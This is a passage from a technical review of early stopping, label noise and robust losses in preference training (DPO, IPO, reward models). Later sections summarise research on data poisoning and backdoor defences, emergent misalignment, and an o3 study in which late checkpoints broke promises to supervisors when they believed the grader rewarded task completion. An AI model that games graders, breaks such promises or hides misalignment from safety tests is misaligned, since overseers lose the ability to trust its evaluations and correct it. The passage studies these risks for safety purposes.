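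Smoothing stops a single comparison from driving an estimate to infinity. In the continuous version of the method, if the model and the label adjust at the same rate, the margin stops at 0.40. For frequent comparisons with mixed results, Zhu and colleagues prove that the only resting point is complete indifference, so smoothing for too long would erase real preferences. The labels have to change slowly enough for the model to learn the common preferences first.

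They tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, drawing new labels at random according to a 6-billion-parameter reward model's preference probabilities. The noise was therefore known, and close pairs had more label errors. Standard training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the test loss under smoothing kept falling. The comparison somewhat favors smoothing, because they protected it from bad label updates by restoring the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch.

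The team next trained a language model with each method's reward model, using the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. With the standard reward model, true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, while with the smoothed one it kept rising. Stopping the standard reward model's training at its lowest evaluation loss therefore did not prevent overoptimization.

### Traces of training data after DPO

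For DPO, the closest evidence comes from research on privacy. A membership-inference attack tries to tell whether an example was in a model's training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, scored each preference pair by

π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) − π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x).

This score has the same sign as the DPO margin, but it uses the probability ratios rather than their logarithms. The team compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains the language model on scores from a separate reward model. The table shows the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random unseen pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

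| Model | Stack Exchange: DPO | Stack Exchange: PPO | IMDB: DPO | IMDB: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Models trained with DPO on Stack Exchange, where the chosen answer to a technical question is the one with more votes, showed strong signs of having memorized their training pairs. On IMDB, where the chosen film review is the more positive one, those signs almost disappeared in the larger models. Mistral reached 90% accuracy on IMDB within the first fifth of an epoch. Once a model has learned a simple rule that ranks nearly all pairs correctly, memorizing them does little to improve its accuracy, so training pairs are hard to tell from new ones.

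A score of 0.93 implies a lot of memorization. Suppose the model ranks 65% of unseen pairs in line with their labels, and the scores of training and unseen pairs follow bell curves with the same spread. The model would then agree with the labels on about 99% of its training pairs, which would have to include most of the flipped ones. Feng and colleagues measured only finished models, but if this rough calculation is close, DPO can continue well past any phase in which the model favors the true labels.

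The attack on the PPO model targeted the language model, which had learned from the reward model's scores and not directly from the preference pairs, so the results do not show that reward models memorize less than DPO-trained models do. A reward model could memorize its pairs thoroughly and pass on little of their content. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found a similar contrast outside preference training, where supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions left a much stronger trace than reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, because that reward never used the text of the solutions.

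### Text that IPO models can reproduce

There is some evidence about IPO too, but it concerns a different kind of memorization. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) gave a model the start of a training example and checked whether it completed the rest almost word for word. They excluded completions that a control model not trained on that data also produced.

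After IPO training, Gemma 2B reproduced 18.2% of one set of code examples and Gemma 7B reproduced 19.5%. Gemini Nano, trained with reinforcement learning, reproduced 0.9% when the same examples were used only to train the reward model. The base models differ, but a gap this large probably also reflects the training method. On a second set of examples, which contained invented file paths, the rate was only 0.6% after IPO and zero after reinforcement learning.

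These figures show that IPO's finite target does not prevent a model from memorizing text. They don't measure how often IPO fits a flipped label, because a model can learn to rank two responses without being able to recite either, or recite a response it doesn't rank first.

Pappu and colleagues also compared reward models trained with and without the file-path examples. Those trained on the examples gave clearly different scores to the preferred and rejected ones, while a reward model without that training scored both groups about the same. This comparison resembles a counterfactual test, but it can't separate memorization from learning, because every preferred example had a path that looked like personal information and a model could tell the groups apart by learning that one rule.

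The evidence doesn't establish whether DPO, IPO or reward-model training memorizes flipped pairs fastest. The DPO attack compared different pairs with one another, the IPO test measured recitation, and only the PRISM and Community Alignment experiments measured how training on a pair changed that pair's ranking. The study that ran those experiments leaves DPO to future work.

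## Choosing a stopping point

The reward models trained on PRISM and Community Alignment ranked new pairs best after one epoch, while most of those in the *RewardBench 2* experiments improved with a second epoch. No fixed number of epochs suits every run, so a developer who wants to stop before a model fits its flipped pairs has to watch some signal during training, and each of the usual signals depends on an assumption.

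| Signal | What the developer needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean held-out pairs | Trusted labels | Ranking two given responses well goes with writing good ones |
| Accuracy on noisy held-out pairs | Only held-out data | The same, and that flips are random |
| Loss on held-out pairs | Only held-out data | Changes in confidence don't hide changes in ranking |
| Training error reaching the flip rate | The flip rate | The model fits every clean pair before any flipped one |
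| Fluctuation of predictions | Many passes or frequent checkpoints | Fitting wrong labels makes predictions less stable |
| Distance from the reference model | Samples from the model | Quality peaks at a known distance |
| Win rate | A judge | The judge has the developer's standards |

### What noisy held-out pairs can show

Few developers have held-out pairs with trusted labels. Most set aside part of the training data, with the same kinds of error in it. Suppose random flips affect a fraction ε of these pairs and the model ranks a share a of them correctly. It agrees with the recorded label on a share a of the clean pairs and 1 − a of the flipped ones, so its measured accuracy is on average

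(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

If ε is below one half, measured accuracy rises whenever true accuracy does. Checkpoints therefore keep their order on average, but the differences between them are multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.3, a 2-point gain in true accuracy appears as a 0.8-point gain in measured accuracy.

Label noise shrinks the measured accuracy gap between two checkpoints, but not the chance error in that gap. Suppose two checkpoints rank 200 of 2,000 held-out pairs differently, and the better one is right on 120 of those and the other on 80. With 30% of labels flipped, the recorded labels match the better checkpoint on about 108 pairs and the other on about 92, so the gap falls from 2 percentage points to about 0.8. The standard error of the gap is about 0.7 points (√200 / 2,000) with or without the flips. The worse checkpoint would therefore come out ahead about 13% of the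 time, compared with 0.2% if the labels were clean.

A developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to make up for the flipped labels, which is 6.25 times as many at ε = 0.3. At that noise rate, 320 carefully relabelled pairs are worth as much as 2,000 noisy ones, so relabelling a few hundred pairs may be the cheapest improvement available.

The formula also assumes that the flip rate is the same on pairs where the checkpoints differ as on other pairs. If later training mostly improves the ranking of near ties, where perhaps 45% of labels are wrong, a true gain of 2 points appears as a measured gain of 0.2 points, which is too small to detect with 2,000 pairs.

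Systematic flips can reverse the order in which held-out accuracy ranks checkpoints. Suppose annotators always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. A model that ranks every pair by quality then matches 70% of the held-out labels, while a model that ranks by length alone matches all of them. Held-out accuracy would be highest for the checkpoint that had most completely learned the annotators' mistake, and more held-out data from the same annotators would make selecting that checkpoint more likely.

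### Why loss can favour a different checkpoint

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, whereas loss also depends on its size, so overconfidence alone can raise it. Flipped labels make this worse. Let m be a pair's margin measured against the true label. Reversing the label adds exactly m to the DPO or reward-model loss, because −log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m. With random flips, the expected loss on held-out pairs is therefore

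noisy loss = clean loss + ε × (average m).

For IPO, the added term is 2ε × (average m). In both cases, noisy labels penalize a model for being confidently right. The table compares two invented checkpoints of a DPO model at ε = 0.3, with margins of equal size on every pair.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75% | 80% |
| Size of each margin | 0.5 | 1.5 |
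| Accuracy on noisy labels | 60% | 62% |
| Loss on clean labels | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Loss on noisy labels | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The later checkpoint is better on both accuracies and on the clean loss. Its noisy loss is worse, and is even higher than the 0.69 of a model that guesses. A developer who stopped at the lowest noisy loss would have stopped too early.

### Signals from the training pairs alone

Song and colleagues tested two stopping rules for image classifiers in their Prestopping method. One stops training where the error on a clean validation set is lowest. The other needs no validation set, only the flip rate. If 30% of the labels are wrong, training stops when the classifier disagrees with 30% of its training labels. This point is not quite ideal, because networks fit some mislabelled examples before they have fitted every clean one. Song and colleagues found that this rule worked less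 well than clean validation.

Their target is the moment when the share of fitted examples that have correct labels equals the share of correctly labelled examples that the network has fitted. These shares have the same numerator, so they are equal whenever the number of fitted examples matches the number of correctly labelled ones. Reaching that moment is therefore no evidence that the examples the network has fitted are the correctly labelled ones.

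Stopping when training error falls to the noise rate suits preference pairs badly, because preferences are hard to predict. Suppose 30% of pairs are flipped and the model ranks 70% of all pairs correctly without memorizing any. It disagrees with 42% of its training labels. If it memorizes clean and flipped pairs equally readily and its general preferences stay the same, it has to memorize about 29% of the pairs to reach 30% training error. At that point it agrees with the wrong label on half of the flipped pairs. In a single pass, training error might never fall to the noise rate, because it is measured on pairs the model hasn't trained on yet, and memorization doesn't reduce error on those.

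The rule also requires a good estimate of the flip rate, but estimates for real preference data vary widely. The kind of noise can matter too. Song and colleagues found that networks began memorizing wrong labels earlier when each class had one typical wrong label than when errors were spread evenly over all classes.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* proposes a stopping rule, Label Wave, that requires neither clean labels nor a known flip rate. After each epoch, the rule counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, averages the count over a few epochs, and stops training at the first minimum of this average. In image classifiers, the count fell while the networks learned shared patterns and rose again when they began to fit wrong labels, at about the same time as the test error rose. Predictions for clean examples also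 became unstable, and after the turning point the networks no longer classified more than half of these examples correctly for eight epochs in a row.

For preference pairs, one could count the margins that change sign between checkpoints. Recognizing a minimum takes three counts, so with one checkpoint per epoch it takes at least four epochs, which is more than most preference training uses. Scoring a fixed sample of training pairs several times per epoch would avoid this problem, but ambiguous pairs would still add noise, because margins near zero can change sign after trivial updates. The learning rate also often decays towards zero, which makes predictions stabilize whether or not the model is memorizing and could hide the minimum. Label Wave helped the small reward networks of Pan and colleagues, but those could train for hundreds of epochs.

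### Evaluation loss and win rate under DPO

Held-out accuracy at least measures the task a reward model will perform. A DPO model has to write responses, and the measurements for that task are discouraging.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with DPO on UltraFeedback. After each epoch, Llama-3-70B compared the model's answers to 805 prompts with those of the starting model. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. The lowest evaluation loss and the highest win rate came at different checkpoints, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates.

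A simple explanation is that margins keep growing while the model's responses are still improving, and this growing confidence can raise the evaluation loss even as the responses get better. The experiment doesn't test this explanation and used only one training seed, but it shows that the minimum of the evaluation loss can be the wrong place to stop.

Developers can probably monitor response quality during training, although Barla and colleagues argue that they cannot and that early stopping is therefore not an option. In their own timings, generating and judging the 805 answers took about 30 minutes on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model, and an epoch of ordinary DPO took 3.6 hours. Checking the win rate after each epoch would add about a seventh to the training time.

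PEPO, their alternative to stopping, splits the training pairs into two to four separate subsets and trains a small set of added weights on each. To generate text, the ensemble gives each possible next token the lowest probability any member assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With enough members, the win rate levelled off instead of dropping.

PEPO's success is compatible with two causes of the drop. The first is memorized errors. A flipped pair belongs to only one subset, so only one member memorizes it and the others can block the result. But the members could also block odd responses that one of them had come to favour for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

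### Quality can peak within the first epoch

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC on 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. A small β lets a model move far from the reference model. In many runs with a small β, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the epoch and then fell, while the distance from the reference model kept growing.

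A developer who saves one checkpoint per epoch would miss this peak. The decline was worst in the 1-billion-parameter models and mildest under IPO, which showed little or no decline at the largest model size.

Held-out ranking accuracy was no better a guide than loss. Under DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. Under IPO, it had a weak positive correlation, but only because the larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Some of this could be measurement error, since the team used 256 prompts, which gives each accuracy and win rate a standard error of around 3 points. Errors already in the labels would also have shrunk the differences in accuracy. Still, the win rates clearly rose and then fell, and accuracy did not follow that pattern.

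Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the way preference losses compare the two responses in a pair without directly limiting the probability of any other response. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference model gives the first two equal probability. In the data, each of those two beats the other once, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is the same whether the trained model gives the first two 50% each or gives them 0.1% each and the third 99.8%.

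Flips can produce contradictory labels like these, but the mechanism doesn't depend on contradictions. In a toy version of text generation, the team trained a small network on a single preference with no contradiction, and all three objectives still moved probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

Other results also make flipped pairs an unlikely main cause of the decline. In the simple model with one shared feature, IPO fits flipped pairs sooner than DPO does, yet here IPO declined less. This is only weak evidence, because IPO's target also limits how strongly it can fit an error. The smallest models declined most, although they have the least capacity to memorize. At the peak, the runs had trained on only a quarter of the pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had earlier reported a similar reversal in win rate on HH-RLHF while held-out loss was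 still improving.

### Stopping at a fixed distance

Since win rates rose and fell with distance from the reference model, distance itself might seem a good signal. Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula from earlier work on reward models fitted their results well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, it is

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants to be estimated. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

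To find the peak, a developer needs a and b, which depend on the model and the data. Early checkpoints all lie on the rising part of the curve, where two formulas can fit equally well and still predict different peaks. By the time the win rates show where the curve bends, the developer has already measured the peak that the formula was supposed to predict. Distance is more useful as a warning. If it grows quickly while the win rate stays flat, further training probably carries more risk than benefit.

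### Choosing by task results

Some recent work skips preference metrics and chooses checkpoints by how well the model performs its task. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared 16 DPO runs of a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent. The training data was just 161 pairs of actions, taken from the agent's own successful and failed attempts. These are three of the runs:

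| Steps | Learning rate | β | Accuracy on pairs | Average margin | Implicit reward of chosen actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.20 | 93% | 2.83 | +0.03 | Best task score of the 16 |
| 150 | 0.000005 | 0.20 | 91% | 3.93 | −0.28 | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.000008 | 0.15 | 94% | 5.05 | −1.16 | Lost earlier skills in airline and retail tasks |

Choosing by accuracy or margin would have meant picking the last of these runs. Tang found that the implicit reward of the chosen actions was the most useful signal. A negative value means training has made the correct action less likely, however large the margin.

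This signal doesn't carry over to preference training in general. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit reward of chosen responses was already falling while win rates improved. They point out that this is expected when developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. The average log-ratio on those responses is then roughly minus the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, so it becomes negative as soon as the model changes, and stopping at that point would leave the model hardly trained.

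Tang also chose the best of 16 runs using the same tasks as the final score, so the reported gain from DPO, from 0.338 to 0.355, is probably exaggerated. Picking a checkpoint by win rate creates the same problem. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2.7 points better than it is. Checkpoints from one run usually have similar errors, so the real exaggeration should be smaller. Using a separate set of prompts for the final measurement avoids this exaggeration.

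Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, chose their DPO checkpoints by accuracy on a development set of tasks, not by evaluation loss. Their detailed comparison of the two criteria comes from supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO. They trained agents on three edited versions of the same data, and evaluation loss was lowest at about step 600 for all three. One agent's accuracy on four benchmarks then dropped from 50.0% to 45.1%. For the other two, accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.7 points by the end of training. Those rises are small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that training past the lowest loss harmed these two agents.

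The largest test of validation loss comes from Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. They then compared the finished model with the lowest validation loss to the others of its size. On a scale where 0 is the best model and 1 the worst, the lowest-loss model averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on fixed tests such as mathematics and science questions. If scores were evenly spread, a random choice would average 0.5.

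Part of the problem is that DPO losses at different values of β are not comparable. If training multiplies the odds of the chosen response by e⁴⁰ on every pair, the loss is 0.51 when β is 0.01 and 0.18 when β is 0.04, even though the language model is identical. But Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates at a fixed β, and the rank correlation between low loss and good results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

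These comparisons are between separate runs, so they don't directly show that loss is a poor guide within one run, where β stays the same. Mahadik and colleagues also scored intermediate checkpoints on the benchmarks. About 30% of the way through training, the ranking of the runs correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. A developer can use the early ranking to drop weak runs, but it doesn't show when to stop a strong one, and the team advises against treating it as a universal stopping rule.

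Task results depend on which tasks the developer picks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was five times the best rate for chat. Two AI judges' rankings of chat quality mostly agreed, but for the smallest model their correlation was −0.27. Judges can also share a bias toward long or flattering answers, so the checkpoint with the highest win rate is not necessarily the best aligned. Evaluation also accounted for about 29% of the study's reported computing time.

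### Which declines flipped pairs could explain

A decline supports the early-learning account only if fitting flipped pairs caused it.

| Decline | Passes over the data | Labels | Could flipped pairs be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO win rates on TL;DR, Liang and colleagues | Between one and three | 20% or 40% flipped on purpose | Plausible, not established |
| DPO, IPO and SLiC win rates on TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues | As little as a quarter of one | Original labels | Probably not the main cause |
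| DPO win rates on UltraFeedback, Barla and colleagues | Several | Original AI labels | Unknown |
| Task scores after DPO, Tang | At least five | Filtered for correctness | Unlikely |
| Task accuracy in supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues | About two | No preference labels | No |

Tang's agent trained on each pair many times and probably memorized them. But Tang had used the benchmark's annotations to discard pairs whose rejected action was correct, so probably few of the memorized pairs had flipped labels.

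The runs with deliberately flipped labels are still the most likely to show a decline caused by flips. Confirming the cause would require a full control run without flips, with win rates for every checkpoint.

A developer with only one run can narrow down the cause of a falling win rate by also tracking accuracy on a few hundred clean held-out pairs. If both fall, the model may be harmed by memorizing flipped labels, although overfitting to correct labels could look the same. If only the win rate falls, the developer should stop at its peak, because a rule based on accuracy would let training run too long.

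## Whether stopping early can count as an alignment safeguard

Stopping DPO when the win rate peaks is sensible, but a safeguard must meet a higher standard because people will rely on it when they decide whether to release a model. It must address a stated threat, such as random labelling errors that lead a model to give dangerous medical advice. It also needs stated conditions under which it works, a way to check those conditions in a particular training run, and a known failure rate.

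The case for early stopping as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. Harmful labels are a minority.
2. The model fits them later than good labels.
3. The developer can detect the boundary between the two phases.
4. A model stopped at that boundary behaves as the good labels intend.

The argument works only if all four hold. If each held in 80% of training runs, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%.

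### Harmful labels as a minority

Overall error rates support this premise. Even in HH-RLHF, about three quarters of the labels are probably right. If the errors are random, correct labels should also outnumber wrong ones on any given topic.

Real labeling errors cluster, though. Suppose 1% of a dataset's pairs concern self-harm, and annotators chose the worse response in 70% of them. These errors add only 0.7 percentage points to the overall flip rate, but the model learns mostly from wrong labels on that topic.

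A developer can look for such clusters by relabelling a sample from each sensitive topic. If 70% of the labels on a topic are wrong, a sample of 50 pairs will contain a majority of wrong labels more than 99% of the time. So this premise is fairly easy to check, but only on topics that someone thinks to sample and on which competent judges agree. The check is poorly suited to self-harm, the topic on which the expert raters in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed most.

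### Harmful labels as the late ones

For random flips, the evidence is fairly good in reward-model training and, less directly, in DPO.

Random errors are probably less dangerous than systematic errors, which can teach a model a general habit such as flattery. The model can learn such a habit as early as it learns a good one, so stopping early may not prevent it.

Developers could reasonably look for systematic errors separately and use early stopping only against random ones. Early stopping would then address a narrower threat than the one stated, and its value would depend on how much harm memorized random errors do on new prompts, which may be very little.

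Deliberately corrupted data poses a similar problem. Someone who tampers with training data usually wants the model to learn a consistent pattern, which it may learn early. In the image classifiers of *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss on corrupted examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones for all nine types of corruption. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2024) found that networks learned some types faster than clean images and others more slowly, so the order of learning alone cannot identify corrupted examples. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier studies altered models by corrupting less than 1% of the preference data. Some defences rely on influence rather than timing. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that remove or down-weight the pairs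 whose reversal would change the gradient most.

Models can also fit good labels late in training. The reward models trained on PRISM had to memorize users' choices of refusals, so an earlier checkpoint would favour compliance even where refusing was right. Training longer would do little for new prompts. The remedy is more data about when to refuse, regardless of when training stops.

### Finding the boundary

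The losses of clean and flipped pairs overlap even in Zhang and colleagues' reward-model experiment, where the order of learning is clearest. The timing also varies between preferences. A rare preference may have no phase in which the model fits the true labels, in which case no stopping point would work for it.

However, a developer may not need an exact boundary. It could be enough to notice when memorization becomes substantial, which a developer can do by planting flipped labels. The developer picks 1,000 training pairs at random, reverses the labels of half of them, and tracks how often the model agrees with the recorded labels in each half. Without memorization, the two rates add up to about 100%, and memorization raises the sum. The standard error of the sum is about 3 points, so a developer would probably notice once the model had memorized around 10% of the pairs. In a dataset of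 60,000 pairs, the 500 planted errors would raise the share of flipped labels by less than 1 point.

This check covers only random flips, and it can show that memorization has begun but not that it is doing harm. Accuracy on noisy held-out pairs is a more direct measure of harm, but it can favour the wrong checkpoint when the flips are systematic. PEPO uses an ensemble of models, which avoids the need to choose a stopping point but doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

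### What a stopped model does

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a high score on an imperfect reward goes with real quality early in training, but that the two diverge later under strong optimization. If so, stopping early could improve a model's behaviour even when no label is wrong.

The summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model can rank responses in line with the good labels and still write bad responses. An early checkpoint has also learned less from every kind of label, including good labels about rare dangers.

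The closest thing to a direct test uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, without preference pairs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on code with security flaws. Earlier researchers had found that such training can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For the open models, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the difference in alignment was not statistically significant.

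Seven training runs of open models ended in misalignment. In five of them, the last safe checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. The results were much worse for 12 models trained on reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after 39% of the progress on average, and no model had a safe checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task.

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the medical data was too close in content to the behaviour they were measuring. Harmful preference labels are often similarly close to the behaviour of concern. Labels that favour dangerous advice directly train the model to give it, so the medical result may be the better guide to such labels.

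Five successes in seven runs also leave the success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 96%, even if we ignore that some runs used the same model. The safe stopping point for Qwen3-235B varied with the random seed. It came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in another, so a rule based on the first would have stopped the second far too late. When the team used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may have hidden some of the misalignment without preventing it.

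### A stopping rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a stopping rule for agents trained on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. Under Goodhart's law, optimizing a proxy hard enough eventually lowers the true reward. The rule provably stops training before that happens, provided the developer knows how different the two rewards could be.

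The proof represents an agent's behaviour as a point, η, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The proxy reward R and the true reward are directions in the same space, and θ is the largest possible angle between them. Training moves the point in the direction of R until it reaches a limit on what any behaviour can achieve. The point then has to turn and follow that limit, and later turns take it further from the direction of R.

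Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with R. It could then make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true reward, which may start to fall once that total exceeds 90°. The rule therefore stops training as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in η) < sin(θ) · ‖R‖.

The right-hand side uses the part of R that the agent's behaviour can affect. With θ = 30°, training stops when the proxy reward is rising less than half as fast as it would if training moved directly in the proxy's direction.

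Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated problems, such as finding a path across a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the stopping rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops training while the actual one is still rising.

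This comes close to a safeguard in the full sense, since it has a stated threat and an explicit condition, and it does not fail when that condition holds. But the condition is hard to check. If the real angle is larger than the developer's θ, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

The angle can be large, as a rough example shows. Suppose a reward model has learned to score only length, and the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. If every margin has the same size, the cosine of the angle between the model's margins and the true ones is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the angle is about 66°. A developer who assumed 30° would have no guarantee. Random flips matter less because, with enough data, they barely change the direction a model first learns, as Im and Li prove for a simplified setting. The bound on θ therefore mainly has to cover systematic errors, and developers can't measure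 those using labels from the same annotators. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but that would again require trusted labels.

The rule is also harder to apply to language models because developers can only approximate η by sampling many responses, which takes a lot of compute and gives a noisy estimate. The rule assumes a fixed proxy reward, so it fits the reinforcement-learning stage that follows reward-model training but doesn't apply directly to DPO or IPO, where the implicit reward changes with the model.

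### Later checkpoints that follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found an alignment problem that grew during training. They studied checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, to test whether the model acted on what it believed the automated grader rewarded or on what users and developers wanted.

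Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and a company leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

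| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader than the earlier checkpoint's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The grader's influence also rose on average across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as quotation mark style, although the trend was unclear on some of them.

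This is a reason to examine checkpoints during reinforcement learning, but it isn't evidence about pairwise losses. In the o3 run, the model produced its own answers, a grader scored them, and training reinforced those that scored well, so there were no preference pairs that could be flipped. DPO, IPO and reward-model training instead adjust margins on a fixed set of recorded choices. The tendency to follow the grader could also grow when every score is correct, because following the grader and following the developer earn the same reward whenever the two agree. The experiment also didn't test whether the early checkpoint was good enough to use.

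The result matters for how a developer picks a checkpoint. If a model is honest only where it predicts that graders will reward honesty, it may pass a safety test for a reason that no longer applies after release. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score could then favour such a model.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

There appears to be no published failure rate for early stopping on preference pairs, so it can't yet count as a safeguard. Several alternatives make more definite promises:

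| Method | Main threat | What the developer needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Random flips | The flip rate | A loss that is correct on average |
| Label smoothing | Overconfidence in noisy labels | A rough flip rate | A finite target for every margin |
| Relabelling a sample | Wrong labels of any kind | Trusted judges | An error rate with a known margin of error |
| Held-out safety tests | Harmful behaviour from any cause | Realistic test prompts | A limit on the failure rate for similar prompts |

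Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the average effect of random flips from the DPO loss. With L(z) = −log σ(z) as the ordinary loss at margin z, the robust loss is

[(1 − ε) · L(z) − ε · L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the robust loss is 4/3 of the loss on the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss on the reversed one. Suppose the model ranks the better response ahead by a margin of 2. The robust loss is then −0.54 if the pair is clean and 2.79 if it is flipped. With 80% clean and 20% flipped pairs, it averages 0.13, the same loss ordinary DPO would give with perfect labels. Ordinary DPO on these noisy labels averages 0.53.

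Label smoothing adds the reversed loss, whereas robust DPO subtracts it: (1 − ε) · L(z) + ε · L(−z). This reduces the model's confidence but doesn't undo the effect of the flips. If 90% of competent judges prefer response A and 20% of labels are then flipped, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. With features shared by all pairs, A's lead settles at 1.05 under ordinary DPO and 0.59 under label smoothing. Under robust DPO it settles at 2.20, the same as with clean labels.

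Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the trained model. For models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on d parameters, up to a normalizing term, the error with n pairs is at most of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

A flip rate of 20% multiplies this bound by 1.67, so a developer would need 2.8 times as many pairs to keep the bound the same. A rate of 40% multiplies it by 5, and the developer would need 25 times as many pairs. For neural networks, the bound contains an extra term that doesn't vanish with more data, so the guarantee is much weaker for real language models.

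In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A separate classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped the labels on 40% of the 10,000 training pairs. The table gives the average true reward, where 1 is roughly the maximum.

| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | Label smoothing | IPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
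| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

This experiment includes a clean-label control, which the DPO results on noisy summaries lacked. Quality stayed at 0.99 throughout with clean labels, so the flips must have contributed to the lower scores. With flipped labels, ordinary DPO did best at the first measurement, and stopping there would have avoided about half of the quality loss the flips had caused by the end. IPO declined only slightly.

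DPO's early drop can't come from memorizing repeated examples, though, because at 16 pairs per step, the model had trained on only 6,400 pairs by step 400 and was still on its first pass through the data. The partial recovery by step 600 looks more like unstable training than a steady shift from learning good labels to learning bad ones.

Label smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO here, but it helped when the team trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, raising the final reward from 0.78 with the ordinary loss to 0.87. The robust loss reached 0.94 in the same setup.

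### The flip rate as a weak point

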